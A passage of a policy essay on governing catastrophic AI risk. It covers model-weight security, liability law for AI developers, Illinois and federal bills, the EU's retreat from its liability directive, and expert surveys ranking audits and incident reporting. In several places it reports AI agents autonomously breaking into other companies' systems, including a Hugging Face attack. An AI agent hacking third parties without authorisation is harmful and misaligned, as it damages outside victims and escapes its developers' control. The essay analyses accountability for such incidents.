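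The reported facts fit this pattern. The two leading developers are at about the level that protects them from criminals and competitors, and below the level that would protect everyone else from a hostile state. This doesn't prove that they lack the incentive. SL4 is difficult and slow to build, so a company that sincerely wanted it might be in the same place today, and Anthropic says it is investing heavily. Spending would be better evidence. Faisal reports that Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, sees a mismatch between what the laboratories say about risk and what they spend on security, and thinks the government should require them to do more.

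Competition adds a second problem. If two developers have equally capable models, a state can steal from whichever has the weaker defences, so the first company to reach SL4 pays the full cost while the public remains almost as exposed as before. A rule covering every frontier developer in the country would remove that disadvantage against domestic competitors but not foreign ones. Developers might accept such a rule more readily if the government paid some of the cost, and RAND expected reaching SL5 to require help from the national-security community anyway.

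## Can liability unite the camps against industry's opposition?

Developers stop at a moderate level of weight security partly because other people would bear most of the damage from a theft. Liability law is the traditional way to put such losses back on the company that could have prevented them. Because victims sue after the harm, officials don't have to work out beforehand which precautions a laboratory needs, so the idea appeals even to people who dislike regulation. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety was that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Victims' families, trial lawyers and many people who fear catastrophe also want liability, though they mean something stronger than Bessent does.

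### How a developer could come to owe damages

In a negligence case, the victim has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. American courts often weigh the cost of a precaution against the expected loss it would have prevented, a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Suppose a developer skips a $1 million safeguard that would have removed a 10 percent chance of a $50 million loss. The safeguard would have prevented an expected loss of $5 million, so skipping it was careless. A developer that bought every safeguard worth its cost would not be liable for a disaster that happened anyway.

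Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. US law applies this rule to oil spills and nuclear accidents (PPC Land, 2026). The rule matters most for decisions that courts rarely question, such as whether to release a model. A developer that tests a dangerous model carefully and then releases it may well satisfy a negligence standard. Under strict liability, it also has to weigh the risk that remains after testing, because it will pay for any resulting harm.

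Product liability, the law of defective goods, combines strict liability and negligence. In most US states, a maker is strictly liable for an item that left the factory different from its design, while a claim about a bad design or a missing warning usually depends on what a reasonable maker would have done. Every copy of a model is identical, so suits against AI developers would mostly concern design and warnings. Courts have not settled whether a model counts as a product.

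Victims' advocates want compensation, but they also want families to be able to sue without waiting for an official to act, and judges to be able to order companies to hand over internal documents. In May 2026 a lawyer for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, testified for an Illinois bill, H.B. 5044, that would let courts hold chatbot providers strictly liable for the harm their products cause (EPIC, 2026).

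People who fear catastrophe have other reasons to support liability. Under the state transparency laws, officials compare a developer with a plan that it wrote itself, whereas a court would apply an outside standard. Liability also covers dangers that nobody thought to list in a safety framework. A sceptic who is sure that AI will never cause a disaster should expect a rule about paying for disasters to cost almost nothing, because nobody will ever have to pay. This is about as close as catastrophe policy gets to a no-regret argument, though insurers and investors may charge for a risk that the sceptic considers imaginary, and lawyers will bring some weak cases.

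### Why liability is weakest against the worst outcomes

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer worth $50 billion runs a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. A safeguard that costs $200 million a year would halve that chance. It would save society an average of $500 million a year (0.05 percent of $1 trillion), far more than it costs, so a court using Judge Hand's test would call the developer negligent for leaving it out. But the developer can't lose more than its $50 billion, so under strict liability the safeguard saves it an average of only $25 million a year, and it declines to buy it. The developer would need to have $400 billion at stake for the safeguard to pay for itself.

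Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Steven Shavell showed in 1986 that negligence can give a company in this position a stronger reason to take care than strict liability does. Under a negligence rule a careful company owes nothing, so the safeguard removes the developer's whole expected payment of $50 million a year (0.1 percent of $50 billion). Under strict liability it removes only half, or $25 million. A developer would therefore buy a $40 million safeguard under negligence and refuse it under strict liability. This advantage depends on courts being able to tell which safeguards reasonable care requires, and nobody has settled that for frontier AI.

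Victims would also struggle to prove their case. If a terrorist released an engineered virus, victims would have to show that he used a particular model, that it gave him help he couldn't have found elsewhere, and that the developer could have prevented this. If he ran an open-weight model on his own computer, there may be no record of its output. Even with proof of all this, a court might decide that the terrorist's crime, not the model, caused the deaths. If victims could prove such a case only one time in five, the developer's yearly saving under strict liability would fall from $25 million to $5 million.

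Even the $50 billion is optimistic, because much of it would be share value, which would collapse after news of the disaster. No one could enforce liability after a disaster that killed most people or brought down the courts. The company's executives already have strong reasons to avoid such a disaster, and liability would not add to them.

Liability works much better for mid-sized harms. If an AI agent attacked hospital computers without human oversight and did $5 billion in damage, that could count as a catastrophe under the three state laws, and the developer in the example could pay for all of it. So tort law (the law of civil wrongs) can cover a good part of what statutes call catastrophic risk, but very little of what worries the people most afraid of AI.

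### Insurance and punishment for near misses

One repair is to require developers to carry insurance, so that more money is available to pay claims. The Price-Anderson Act already requires this of nuclear operators in the United States, who buy their own cover and fund shared pools that pay when it runs out. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the pools paid roughly $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to PPC Land. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called compulsory cover "a decent step" for AI, because insurers would have a reason to work out how large the risks are.

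In the example, another $50 billion of cover would raise the safeguard's value to the developer from $25 million to $50 million a year, a quarter of what it costs, if the insurer cut the premium exactly in line with the risk. The insurer could hardly be that exact, since it would have to detect that a safeguard had halved a 1-in-1,000 chance without any past disasters to learn from. Price-Anderson also caps what the industry can owe, which is why Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability, objects to copying the nuclear model. Scientists largely agree on which rules prevent nuclear accidents, but there is no such agreement for AI. If the government covered the largest losses without equally strict regulation, Weil told Politico, it would be giving up on reducing the risk.

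In a 2024 paper on tort law and catastrophic AI risk, Weil proposes collecting the money before the catastrophe. Courts would add punitive damages when an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a huge one. Suppose that there are 100 such near misses for every catastrophe, that each does $20 million in damage, and that the safeguard also halves the number of near misses. The developer could not pay $950 billion of the trillion-dollar loss, so courts would spread that amount over the 100 near misses, adding $9.5 billion in punitive damages to each. The safeguard cuts the chance of a near miss from 10 to 5 percent a year, which saves the developer an expected $475 million on top of the $25 million from before. The developer then has the same $500 million incentive to buy the safeguard that society has, so it buys it.

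An award of $9.5 billion for $20 million in damage is 475 times the harm, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003, in *State Farm v. Campbell*, that few punitive awards beyond a single-digit ratio would be constitutional. The award also assumes 100 near misses for each catastrophe, which is a guess. If there are 1,000, the right award is $950 million, and if there are only ten, it is $95 billion, more than the company has. Experts disagree about the odds of catastrophe by much larger factors than that, and a jury would have to choose a number. So this repair brings back the dispute that shared measures are supposed to avoid, since a juror who rules out catastrophe would set the extra damages at zero.

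Heavy liability for near misses also conflicts with incident reporting. A company that expects to owe $9.5 billion for a near miss has a strong reason to hide it, so lawmakers would have to punish concealment even more heavily than the near miss itself. In practice, liability can probably do no more about near misses than make companies pay for the damage they actually cause, with somewhat larger awards when they were reckless.

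### Illinois, where two laboratories backed opposite bills

Industry's opposition to liability has not been uniform. On 4 February 2026 Bill Cunningham, a Democratic state senator in Illinois, introduced SB 3444, which would have shielded developers of frontier models from suits over "critical harms". OpenAI supported the bill, while Anthropic opposed it and backed SB 3261. Illinois then enacted a different bill, SB 315, the audit law.

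| | SB 3444 | SB 3261 | SB 315 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations or more than $100 million of computing | Frontier developers with at least $500 million in revenue, chatbot providers with at least $25 million | Mainly frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue |
| What they publish | Safety protocol and transparency report | Public safety and child protection plan | Safety framework, model reports, audit summaries |
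| Effect on liability | No liability for critical harms unless the developer caused them intentionally or recklessly | Liability when a model causes a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress | No new right for private citizens to sue |
| Position of the two laboratories | OpenAI for, Anthropic against | Anthropic for | Both for |

A critical harm under SB 3444 meant 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. It had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human involvement in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The shield therefore covered only the largest harms. A family that lost a child to a chatbot could still sue, as could the victims of an attack that killed 99 people, but if the attack killed 100, the victims could not sue unless they proved recklessness or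 intent.

To qualify, a developer had to publish its own safety protocol and a report on the model before release. PPC Land describes seven topics that the protocol had to cover, including risk thresholds and the security of unreleased weights. The developer could instead agree to follow the EU's safety rules for the most capable models, or sign an agreement that let a federal agency test its models. Federal testing would have brought in real outside scrutiny, but a developer could write its own plan instead. The act would have lapsed once the federal government adopted overlapping rules.

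OpenAI argued mainly for uniformity. Caitlin Niedermeyer, of its global affairs team, testified for the bill and warned against a patchwork of inconsistent state rules. A better general argument for a liability shield is that a developer that meets a demanding public standard should not face ruin because a terrorist found a way around it. But SB 3444 set no such standard, and *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that the bill had no means of enforcing the safety plan. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the law typically ignores a company's state of mind in dangerous activities, so a test of intent or recklessness set the bar "very low". Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible", and Cesar Fernandez, who handles state policy for Anthropic, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

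The example above suggests that the shield would have mattered little for a trillion-dollar disaster, because the incentive it would have removed was already tiny. It would have mattered most for disasters with damages between $1 billion and what the developer could afford, where the threat of a suit does most to make a company careful.

Cunningham himself wrote in April that the final bill was "highly unlikely" to contain sweeping relief from liability. Scott Wisor of Secure AI cited a poll in which 90 percent of Illinois residents opposed an exemption. His group opposed the bill, and the poll question described the shield in about the least attractive way possible, but opposition that broad is hard to attribute to wording alone. SB 3444 was still in committee on 22 May, according to BillTrack50 (2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global affairs chief, later said that the company's blanket support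 had been an oversight and that it had never supported the shield, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's testimony in favour of a bill whose central provision was the shield.

SB 3261 was the more interesting bill for a coalition because it combined two camps' concerns. According to the synopsis in Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026), the bill covers both frontier developers and large chatbot providers, and lets members of the public report incidents to the attorney general. The law that passed, SB 315, kept the provisions on catastrophic risk but left out those on children. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that lawmakers also amended SB 315 to say that it gave private citizens no path to sue. This is much milder than a liability shield, since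 it leaves people's existing rights under ordinary tort law intact. Still, Anthropic, which had denounced immunity, was content with a law that created no new liability to victims.

### What Congress has proposed

The most complete federal proposal is the *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let individuals, groups of victims, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue in federal court. Victims could win by proving a careless design, an inadequate warning or a broken promise about the product. They could also win by proving that a defect made the product unreasonably dangerous, even if the developer had taken all possible care.

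Some provisions would help against large harms. The definition of "design" includes a model's unexpected skills, so a developer could not argue that nobody designed them. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, a victim could recover from the company that deployed the model. Since deployers usually have less money than developers, this would help victims of a failed start-up or a foreign laboratory more than victims of a trillion-dollar disaster. Developers could not use their terms and conditions to waive victims' rights, and states could pass stronger protections.

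Other parts are less helpful to plaintiffs, who in a design case would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. That is easy if the developer left out a cheap filter, but hard if nobody knows how to train a model to behave reliably.

Industry fairly complains that the bill is too broad. It sets no minimum size and defines AI as any software that uses statistical models to make predictions or decisions, so it would cover a student who publishes a small model as well as OpenAI. It would also seriously affect open-weight developers. They would escape strict liability only for harm caused solely by somebody else's substantial modification, and a court might well find it foreseeable that users would remove a model's safeguards.

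The bill has support from several camps. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* lists endorsements from trial lawyers, parents' groups, the Social Media Victims Law Center and Encode AI, a sponsor of California's SB 53, as well as one AI company, Bria AI. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the text also draws on a model law from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group with close ties to business. Nearly all the endorsers' arguments were about children, consumers and social media. Issue One, which campaigns on money in politics, mentioned national security, but none of the endorsers mentioned mass death.

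The break-ins of summer 2026 shifted attention to hacking, where existing law has a gap. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the access was unauthorised. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that no human at the laboratories told the agents to attack anyone. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the Hugging Face attack, they would read like an indictment with a confession attached. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, would still not bring a charge under the present law. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks prosecutors have some room to bring charges, because after several such attacks a developer can no longer say it didn't know what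 its agents could do.

Hawley used a Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September to argue for closing the gap. He and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, then introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a report from Taiwan, the bill would amend the hacking law to make developers criminally and civilly liable if they knew or should have known that their agents could hack but did not put reasonable safeguards in place. It would make operators liable if they knew that their agents would recklessly cause damage. Federal and state attorneys general could prosecute, and Murphy said that executives could go to prison. Prison solves part of the judgment-proof problem, because bankruptcy doesn't protect an executive from a prison sentence.

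Ohm told the same hearing that Congress should adopt strict liability for developers. On 7 October Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that comes close, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. Stanciuc reports that it would hold developers responsible for harm even when they took reasonable care, and Wu (2026) adds in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue. That matters because Hugging Face never agreed to OpenAI's terms of service, and most victims of a rogue agent would not have agreed to the developer's terms either.

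Bessent and David Sacks oppose new rules because they say existing liability laws would work better. That position would place little burden on industry if those laws turn out not to apply. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, told Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, that it was still unsettled whether AI companies had a legal duty to secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users shared the responsibility. Stanciuc also reports Weil's warning that existing law might hold nobody responsible if an agent did something that would be a crime for a person.

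### Officials who sue, and a European retreat

California's attorney general has tried to get around the problem of intent by suing OpenAI under nuisance and unfair competition laws, neither of which requires proof that the company meant its agents to attack anyone. The court orders he wants matter for catastrophic risk because a judge can make a solvent company change its model testing now, without estimating the damages from a disaster that hasn't happened.

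That makes the suit the closest thing so far to liability for a near miss, though the precedents are mixed. Californian cities and counties won a nuisance case against makers of lead paint, but Oklahoma's highest court threw out one against Johnson & Johnson over opioids in 2021. Penalties for unfair competition are at most $2,500 per violation, too little to matter to OpenAI unless the court counts a great many violations. Some lawmakers want to go further and have federal officials enforce a general duty of care.

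In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases could have presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year.

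The EU did keep a revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026. Victims do not have to prove fault. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination, so the ethics camp lost more from the withdrawal than the catastrophe camp did. Someone rejected by a biased hiring system still has to show, under ordinary national law, what went wrong inside a system she can't see.

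### Who has joined, and what industry gets in return

Liability has brought the ethics and catastrophe camps closer together than any of the five shared measures has, except perhaps audits. Encode AI and Secure AI, which work on catastrophic risk, have sided with parents and trial lawyers, as have some Republicans. Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* reports that Florida's attorney general accuses OpenAI of facilitating a mass shooting at a state university. It says the attorney general wants fines, payments to victims and outside monitors for companies whose chatbots are involved in crimes.

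The security camp has mostly stayed out of the debate over liability. Hawley's hearing was about threats to national security, but Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that his Republican colleagues Rick Scott and Joni Ernst talked mainly about keeping up with China. The witnesses closest to the catastrophe camp may well support liability, but they also focused on other measures. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wanted mandatory evaluations during development, and Daniel Kokotajlo wanted the government to move computing power away from automated AI research.

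Industry is much more divided over immunity than over new liability. Anthropic opposed the Illinois shield but did not campaign for strict liability, and both laboratories supported SB 315 even though it doesn't allow private suits. Smaller developers have more to fear from the AI LEAD Act than large ones, because start-ups often can't pay for lawyers. If Congress seriously considered a strict-liability bill, I expect most of the industry would oppose it.

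Some politicians have openly offered limited liability in return for transparency. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits over professionals' use of their tools if they disclosed how their models work. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* calls this "transparency as the price of limited liability". According to PYMNTS, Lummis says the bill does not grant blanket immunity, because doctors, lawyers and financial advisers would remain responsible for their advice. SB 3444 offered a similar exchange on much worse terms for the public, and it failed.

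The transparency laws that did pass in California, New York and Illinois left victims' existing rights in place but gave them no new right to sue when a developer breaks its safety plan. A bipartisan House draft, which Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes, would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, but would also bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Victims could probably still sue under ordinary negligence law, because it applies to everyone. The bills that Weil has helped to write in New York and Rhode Island would be much more vulnerable to that ban because they single out AI developers.

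## Do experts rank the shared measures highest?

Legislators in California, New York and Illinois required disclosure and reporting, and Illinois also required audits, partly because large developers would accept them. Several research teams have asked experts whether such measures would work. Their panels mostly ranked audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protection near the top, at least when they could assume competent enforcement. One panel that also had to judge each policy's feasibility ranked mandatory audits among the least promising.

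### The 2024 ranking

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* gives the most detailed ranking. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute and his colleagues approached 303 specialists, and 76 answered. Of those 76, 29 worked on AI safety, 14 on discrimination and bias, 13 on democratic processes, 12 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 8 on critical infrastructure.

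The experts considered 27 measures that developers of the largest models could take. For each one, they said how strongly they agreed that it would effectively reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, weapons and other serious threats to public health, and harmful bias. They then chose the ten they thought would work best together.

Uuk and colleagues told the experts to assume that the law required each measure, companies carried it out well and a competent regulator oversaw it. Experts could still mark a measure as infeasible, but only if they thought the science was not ready. At least 91 percent considered each measure feasible.

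Incident reporting, which the survey combined with sharing security information, drew the most agreement. Between 70 and 91 percent of the experts agreed that it would reduce the risk, depending on the risk. The range was 62 to 87 percent for third-party audits of models before release and 66 to 75 percent for whistleblower protection. Experts also included these three measures most often in their lists of ten, with 49 votes for audits, 42 for incident reporting and 41 for whistleblower protection. Risk assessment before release got 40, so a few votes could have changed the order of the last three.

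The range across risks is as informative as the average, because a no-regret measure should be useful whichever risk proves serious. Whistleblower protection comes close to meeting that standard, with only nine points between its highest and lowest support. Support for weight security falls from 66 percent for weapons to 36 percent for bias, and support for restrictions on a model's capabilities falls from 75 to 33 percent. These differences fit the camps' interests. A stolen model may help someone build a weapon, but the theft has little to do with whether a hiring system discriminates.

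The experts' choices also differed by field. Among the AI safety specialists, 76 percent chose audits and 69 percent chose incident reporting, compared with 57 and 47 percent of everyone else. Whistleblower protection was chosen by similar shares of both groups, 52 percent of the specialists and 55 percent of the others, which is some evidence that it appeals across research fields. But only six of the 76 experts worked in industry, so these figures show almost nothing about the views of companies, which have the strongest reasons to resist such protection.

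### What the laws adopted and what they left out

The table compares ten of the 27 measures with the law. The agreement column shows the lowest and highest results across the four risks. The EU column includes the voluntary code of practice.

| Measure | Agreement that it works | Among experts' ten choices | California and New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party audit of a model before release | 62–87% | 64% | No | No, but a yearly audit of the company against its own plan from 2028 | In the code, with exceptions |
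| Incident reporting, including near misses | 70–91% | 55% | Yes, but mostly after harm | Yes, but mostly after harm | Yes, for serious incidents |
| Whistleblower protection | 66–75% | 54% | California: yes, mainly for risk staff. New York: only under general labour law | Yes, for risk staff | Yes, for breaches of EU law |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% | 53% | Yes, by the company's own method | Yes, by the company's own method | Yes |
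| Risk officers, board committees and internal audit | 59–79% | 49% | The company describes its own arrangements | The same, and an auditor checks them | In the code |
| Red lines set by outsiders that force a halt | 51–78% | 45% | No | No | No, though the Commission can restrict a model |
| Weight security | 36–66% | 41% | The company chooses its level | The company chooses its level | "Adequate" protection |
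| Advanced access to models for outside researchers | 66–82% | 39% | No | No | In the code |
| Openness about how a company is governed | 61–67% | 32% | Yes, in the safety framework | Yes, in the safety framework | In the code, mostly to regulators |
| Registration of large training runs in advance | 32–46% | 18% | No | No | Notification above a computing threshold |

Experts most often chose an independent check of the model before its release, which none of the three state laws requires. Illinois instead requires a yearly check of the company. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* describes mandatory third-party audits as rapidly becoming the standard for states, but neither California nor New York requires them.

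The laws also adopted a weaker form of incident reporting than the one experts rated highly in the survey. The survey's version covered near misses and security threats, and several experts stressed near misses in their comments. Negotiators in California and New York removed most of these from the legal definition. The high score for incident reporting is therefore poor evidence for SB 53's reporting clause, which probably didn't cover the Hugging Face attack.

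Several experts cautioned that the value of a risk assessment depends heavily on who carries it out, because a company that wants to release a model has a reason to find it safe. The state laws leave the assessment to that company.

The most neglected measure may be access for outside researchers. Advanced access for vetted researchers had the highest agreement of all 27 measures for harmful bias, at 80 percent, and reached 82 percent for weapons. Ethics researchers would gain more from it than from anything the three states have enacted for frontier developers. Companies may object that access exposes trade secrets, but a law could limit it to vetted people on a company's own premises, as Illinois does for auditors' access to documents.

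Some of the measures that legislators adopted ranked low. The central duty in all three states is to publish a safety framework, which was not on the survey's list. The closest item, openness about how a company is governed, came twentieth of 27 when experts each chose ten. Advance registration of training runs came 24th, although the EU has a version of it.

Registration's low score partly reflects the question. Experts had to say whether it effectively reduces a risk, and a low rating is sensible because registration doesn't make any model safer by itself. It helps by showing officials whom to audit. Asking for a combination of ten measures could have given credit to measures that work by supporting others, but registration did badly there as well.

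### Agreement on almost everything

A high percentage can mean little when experts agree with most of the measures they are asked about, as they did in an earlier survey. In spring 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society what the leading companies should do (*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, 2023). The 51 who replied rated up to 50 statements. On average, 85.2 percent agreed with each practice and 4.6 percent disagreed. Ninety-eight percent endorsed each of five practices: third-party audits of models, tests for dangerous capabilities, risk assessment before release, safety restrictions on use, and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws.

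If five measures all have 98 percent support, a legislator can't use the survey to decide which to pass first. The answers also took little effort, since the median respondent finished in eleven minutes, or about fifteen seconds per statement. An expert can agree with every sensible measure in such a survey, whereas Uuk and colleagues required experts to choose ten of 27 and so give up the rest.

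Staff of the AI companies agreed with the proposed practices more strongly than academics did, averaging 1.54 compared with 1.16 on a scale from −2 to 2. Schuett and colleagues had drawn some of the statements from what the companies already did or planned to do, which may explain part of the difference. The least popular practices, such as notifying other laboratories or avoiding sudden jumps in capability, would involve outsiders or slow a company down. Even so, only 16.2 percent of respondents disagreed with the most contested one.

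Experts who agree on a measure may also have different things in mind. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) collected 831 measures from 13 documents, including both of these surveys, and found that people use "red teaming" to mean different activities. One expert may imagine an independent team with months of access to a model, and another a week of testing by the company's own staff.

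The wording matters for weight security too. None of the experts in the 2024 survey marked "advanced information security" as infeasible, although RAND judged in the same year that protection against the most capable states was not yet possible. The experts presumably had a lower level of security in mind, but the survey doesn't show which.

### Who wrote the list and who answered

Experts can only rank the measures that researchers include. Uuk and colleagues began with 37 measures and cut them to 27, partly based on ratings that 15 people gave before a workshop at an AI safety conference. They favoured measures that experts had recommended for similar risks and that some companies already used. The list covered only actions a developer could take, so it left out licensing, liability and government limits on computing power.

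In their comments, several experts asked for fines, liability for damage, full access to models for government evaluators, and limits on open release above certain risk thresholds. The other experts never rated these proposals, so the survey cannot show that audits and incident reports would do more than them.

The list included one drastic option, "intolerable risk thresholds," under which a third party would set red lines and a developer that crossed one would have to halt development or release immediately. This measure scored better than its place in the table suggests. For weapons risks, 50 percent of experts *strongly* agreed that it would work, compared with 43 percent for audits. For critical sectors, the figures were 46 and 34 percent. Audits come out ahead when mild agreement counts as much as strong agreement.

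Researchers also decide whom to ask. Uuk's institute published the 2023 pause letter, and AI safety specialists were the largest group on the panel. Among them, 55 percent included red lines in their ten, compared with 38 percent of the other experts. A panel with more company lawyers or civil-rights researchers would probably have produced a different order. The institute's involvement does not make the answers wrong, and a majority of the experts from other fields still chose audits. But only a quarter of the people approached replied, and those who already cared about regulating AI may have been more willing to answer.

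### When experts have to judge what is feasible

In a RAND study, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) reached nearly the opposite result on audits. They questioned 24 US experts on AI technology and policy in January and February 2025 using the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds and can revise its answers after seeing those of others. Over three rounds, the experts assessed how desirable and feasible 11 kinds of legal and policy measure would be. Each kind might give developers reasons to prevent a catastrophe.

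The experts were not optimistic about most of the measures, and they grew more sceptical about feasibility as the rounds went on. They rated voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks as the most promising, and mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors as the least promising.

The two panels can both be right. An audit could work well under a competent regulator, as the 2024 survey assumed, and still have poor prospects in Washington. The assumption of competence is also generous. Only 5 percent of the 350 foreign-policy experts the Council on Foreign Relations surveyed about AI in 2035 expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with it, according to Brandt and Segal in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*. If the other 95 percent are right, the agreement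 figures from 2024 overstate what the measures would achieve in practice, probably most of all for audits, which need skilled staff and agreed methods.

The Illinois legislature has since passed an audit requirement almost unanimously, which is some evidence against the RAND panel's pessimism, though the state chose a mild kind of audit. So far, the panel has been right to expect more from the states than from Congress.

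Both panels also supported outside research, which the legislators mostly ignored. The 2024 panel supported access to models, and Romanosky and colleagues recommend structured disclosure programmes and legal safe harbours, which protect researchers from lawsuits when they probe a model in good faith. This makes outside research one of the best-supported measures in the surveys, and it needs less from a regulator than an audit does.

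Other experts think drastic action fairly likely. From 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from specialists and people with strong forecasting records, ran a survey on when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance at 25 percent by 2028 and 50 percent by 2030. Some of the forecasters who expected early action pointed to the EU's enforcement powers, which took effect in August 2026. The question was about what governments will do, so an expert who opposes such a restriction could still have answered 50 percent.

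### How much the measures might help

Experts can all agree that a measure would work and still expect it to do little. Suppose all 100 experts on a hypothetical panel believe that measure A would cut the risk of a catastrophe by 2 percent, while 60 believe that measure B would halve the risk and the other 40 think it would do nothing. A survey that counts agreement ranks A first. But on the panel's average estimate, B would cut the risk by 30 percent, fifteen times as much as A. This kind of ranking therefore tends to favor modest measures that nobody doubts over drastic ones, regardless of which would reduce the risk more.

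In two later studies, experts estimated magnitudes. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts in late 2025. The experts estimated how likely each of 24 AI risks was, within five years, to cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They gave one estimate assuming that governments and organisations carried on as they were, and another assuming that they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risk. The second scenario is close to a no-regret package.

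| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

On these figures, sensible and affordable policies would remove nearly half of the risk from dangerous capabilities and from weapons and cyberattacks. All 24 risks stayed at 5 percent or above. Saeri and colleagues conclude that significantly more action is needed to bring risks of this size down to the levels that risk-governance frameworks typically treat as tolerable.

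The experts were deliberately not told which policies the pragmatic scenario included, for fear that details such as a share of GDP would anchor their answers. One expert may have imagined incident reports and audits, and another a ban on releasing certain models, so the estimate cannot be credited to the five shared measures. The absolute numbers also look high next to the estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030 from forecasting tournaments that counted only far deadlier events. The $100 billion threshold explains part of the gap, since a very bad cyberattack could reach it without killing anybody.

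Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) named the policies in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. They asked 46 specialists in biosecurity and biology, and 22 top generalist forecasters, how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median specialist put the risk at 0.3 percent a year, rising to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. The results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

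The specialists then assumed that AI companies kept the weights of frontier models closed and prevented users from tricking the models into giving forbidden help. They also assumed that companies selling synthetic DNA and RNA in major economies screened their customers and orders. Under both assumptions, the median estimate fell to 0.4 percent, so the safeguards removed about nine tenths of the risk that AI had added.

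This is much more useful to a legislator than a percentage of agreement, but it covers only one kind of disaster, and the specialists had already underestimated how fast AI was improving. Most participants thought that no model would match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments until after 2030, but a test showed that OpenAI's o3 could do so by April 2025.

The safeguards in the study go beyond the five shared measures. One is for gene-synthesis companies to screen orders, but the three state AI laws do not cover those companies. Another is a closed-weights rule, which supporters of open-weight AI would fight.

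## Which provisions do only catastrophe advocates want?

In the 2024 survey, half of the experts strongly agreed that the risk from weapons would fall if outsiders set red lines that force a developer to halt. No US state has adopted such a rule. It is a catastrophe-specific provision, meaning that its main justification is preventing mass death or very large-scale damage. People in other camps may not object to it, but they have little reason to push for it.

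Bargaining helps show which provisions only catastrophe advocates want. If companies offer to stop fighting a bill once its sponsor drops a clause, only the camps that need the clause will try to keep it. By this test, almost every rule that could stop a dangerous model mattered only to the catastrophe camp before 2026. That changed after AI agents broke into other companies' systems in the summer and lawmakers from both parties proposed emergency powers over models. Licences, limits on computing power and a pause in development still have far fewer backers.

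### How each provision would work

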